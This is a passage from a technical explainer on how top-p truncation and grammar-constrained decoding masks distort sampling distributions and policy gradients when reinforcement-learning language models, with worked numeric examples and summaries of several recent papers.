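The two remaining sound options are to apply the stored mask in the update, as DeepSeek does, and to switch truncation off during training, as in the experiments of *Stale but Stable* (2026).

### A top-p set moves with the model

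A safety rule normally stays the same when the policy changes, but a top-p set depends on the model's probabilities. Suppose an update changes the three tokens' probabilities to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. With $p$ at 0.8, a newly built set contains only the first token, so any stored sample of the second token has probability zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. With the stored set, the second token's probability is 0.13/0.95, or 0.14, and its ratio to the old probability is 0.41. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), about agents that operate computers, specifies reusing the stored set and rules out building a new one from the current logits. It configures the mask for the entropy bonus separately, so that setting needs its own check.

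An earlier paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), avoids the problem by taking the top-p set from a copy of the policy that is refreshed only every few steps, so the set stays fixed between refreshes.

Replaying the stored set gives the correct gradient for that set, but it ignores the effect of the set changing. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of just under 0.8, about 0.15 and about 0.05, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The mask keeps the first two, so the sampler picks the first 84% of the time. When the first token's probability reaches 0.8, the mask keeps only that token, and the average reward jumps from 0.84 to 1, which the gradient doesn't account for.

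Top-p can also exclude the right answer just because the model considers it improbable. The learner then can't reinforce that token directly.

### Other mismatches and other masks

Even without truncation, the sampling and training probabilities usually differ slightly, because separate programs compute them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this numerical mismatch in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. It is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks they use.

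Exact importance ratios correct the next-token probabilities on average, but a few huge ratios can dominate the estimate. Yu and colleagues cap each ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. The cap is tighter for confident predictions, where the same numerical disturbance changes the ratio less. It reduces noise but adds a small bias, and it does not correct for truncation. In their tests, it gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models.

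"Mask" can also mean dropping a whole answer from the update. DeepSeek drops an answer with a negative advantage when the current model has moved too far from the one that generated it, as measured by the average logarithm of the token ratios. A tenfold rise in one token's probability and a tenfold fall in another's cancel in this average, so *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) averages the absolute values of the logarithms instead. Compared with a two-sided version of DeepSeek's rule, this raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 61.6% to 63.5% for a smaller model and from 67.3% to 70.4% for a larger one.

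### Grammars: a correct gradient for a changed distribution

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as a database query. *Grammar-constrained decoding* guarantees the format with a mask. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the sampler chooses among them.

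The parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to generate it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model generates a valid ending with probability 0.01, and after B it always does. The mask allows both tokens, so the masked sampler picks A 90% of the time and is then forced into one of the rare valid endings. If the sampler instead draws whole strings from the unmasked model and discards the invalid ones, only about 8% of the accepted strings start with A, because valid strings starting with A have a total probability of 0.009 and those starting with B have 0.1.

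Training the token-by-token policy on the sum of its tokens' masked scores gives the exact gradient of that policy's return. The conditional distribution over whole strings also has a correct gradient, but its normalising constant is the total probability of all valid strings, which is 0.109 here.

The gradient is wrong only when the samples come from one distribution and the score is computed from another. If every valid string earns a reward of 1, the correct gradient for A's logit is zero under either distribution. Without a baseline, code that keeps only valid whole strings but computes their scores with the unmasked model gets an average gradient of −0.82.

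The better distribution depends on the purpose. The conditional distribution preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid strings, while token-by-token masking can force the model into endings that are very unlikely under its original distribution.

### Sampling closer to the conditional distribution

Whole-string rejection is exact and needs only about nine attempts per valid string in the example, but it is too slow on harder tasks. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of the 500 test files that a model generated for the SQLite database without constraints were valid.

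*Sequential Monte Carlo*, which Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed for steering language models, develops several partial strings at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this version:

1. Extend each partial string by one token, drawn from the masked distribution.
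2. Multiply the string's weight by the total probability that the unmasked model gave to the allowed tokens. (This is $Z$ for that step.)
3. When a few strings hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising strings multiply and poor ones disappear.

In the example, a string starting with A has a final weight of 0.01, and one starting with B has a final weight of 1. If nine of ten strings start with A, their share of the total weight is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%, which is the correct share. But 35% of the time all ten start with A, and weighting them can't produce a B. Overall, with ten strings, the method picks A about 39% of the time, which is much better than 90% but still far from 8%.

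Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten strings. When a model had to turn questions into database queries, its accuracy was 53.1% without a mask and 55.9% with one. Weighting the finished strings raised it to 59.7%. The weights made no significant difference when the task was to infer a planning goal. Larger gains came from checks that a grammar can't express, such as simulating a plan. With these checks and resampling, accuracy on the planning task rose from about 8% to 42%, so correcting the mask's distortion explains little of that improvement.

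Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with one masked sample $w$ and revise it repeatedly. Each step cuts the string at a random point and writes a new ending with the mask on. The chain accepts the new string $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the unmasked model's probability and $q$ is the probability of proposing one string from the other. The normalising constant over all valid strings cancels, so nobody has to compute it. If each proposal starts from scratch in the A/B example, the chain always accepts a move from A to B but accepts only 1% of moves from B to A. After ten steps, it is at A 34% of the time, and after forty steps 9%.

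On a set of benchmark grammars, ten steps reduced the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how the chain chose its cut. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the samples as starting inputs for a program that searches software for bugs. Starting from the best variant's samples, the program reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% for masked samples. However, the variants closest to the conditional distribution covered slightly less code than the others.

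A sampler could avoid this repeated work if it had, for each possible next token, the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid output. Multiplying each token's probability by that number and rescaling gives the conditional distribution exactly. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number with a small model that takes the parser's internal state as input and is trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. A logistic regression came closer to the conditional distribution than masking on 12 of 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for an online sampling method. Results on four database queries were more mixed.

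These samplers can also supply training data, but the learner then has to use the score of the conditional distribution. As with rejected continuous actions, it can estimate that score by taking the unmasked score of the sampled string and subtracting the unmasked score of a second, independent valid string. The estimate is correct on average if the sampler has come close enough to its target distribution.

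### Training a model to work with its mask

Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to produce better output under plain masking. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) samples outputs with the mask on and adds one found by *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial outputs. It rewards each output for how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it, both measured by a frozen copy of the model. Each output's baseline is the average reward of the others in its group.

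They deliberately use unmasked probabilities for both the reward and the update, because rescaling hides how unlikely a valid token was. That is a good reason to use them in the reward, which can be any function of the finished string, but not in the update, where the unmasked score omits $\nabla \log Z$ at every masked step. As with GRPO, the group baseline cancels only part of the error.

Their penalty for moving away from the frozen model has a related flaw. It averages the difference in log-probability over the sampled outputs, so its gradient is the average unmasked score. That average would be zero if the outputs were sampled without the mask, but they are sampled with it, so reducing the penalty lowers the total probability of the allowed tokens.

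The method still beat masked decoding of the original model by 9.8 points on average across three tasks and three model sizes. With the smallest model, it reached 0.55 on translating English into sign-language notation, compared with 0.34 for the original model and 0.24 for sequential Monte Carlo. On classifying scientific abstracts, weighting ten samples from the original model did better (0.44 against 0.40). Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their ablations vary the rewards and the sampling but not the score function, so nobody yet knows whether the masked score function would have done better.
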